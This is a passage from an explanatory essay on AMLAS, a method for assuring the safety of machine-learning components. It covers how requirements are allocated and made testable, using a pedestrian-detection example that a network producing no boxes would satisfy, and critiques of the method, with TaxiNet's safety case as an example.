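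AMLAS also tells engineers to consider redundancy when they allocate requirements. Under its guidance, other components may reduce the burden on the network if they do not use machine learning. A satellite receiver that triggers the brakes would qualify. The guidance does not mention a second network, so developers who add one would need to argue separately that its failures are independent of the first network's.

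The next stage turns the allocated requirement into one that developers can test, and this step can lose part of the meaning. In one of the guidance's examples, a car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. The corresponding requirement for the network is that no box it produces may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A network that never produces a box would satisfy this. Hawkins and colleagues do not present their examples as exhaustive, and a real project would add a limit on missed pedestrians if somebody noticed that there was none.

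*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a review of the field, says that safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. If so, they share the weaknesses of performance targets and local robustness. AMLAS organises the evidence for such requirements but doesn't offer a new way to specify behaviour. Graydon and Holloway's complaint that little is known about whether software standards "work" also applies to AMLAS, which has a much shorter record than DO-178C.

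Reviewers can challenge a written assumption, and operators can check it in service. If TaxiNet's safety case included the share of dark images in the data used to measure its error rates, an airline could compare that figure with how much of its aircraft's taxiing happens in the dark. A written assumption can still be false, and reviewers may find a long, well-organised safety case more convincing than its evidence justifies.
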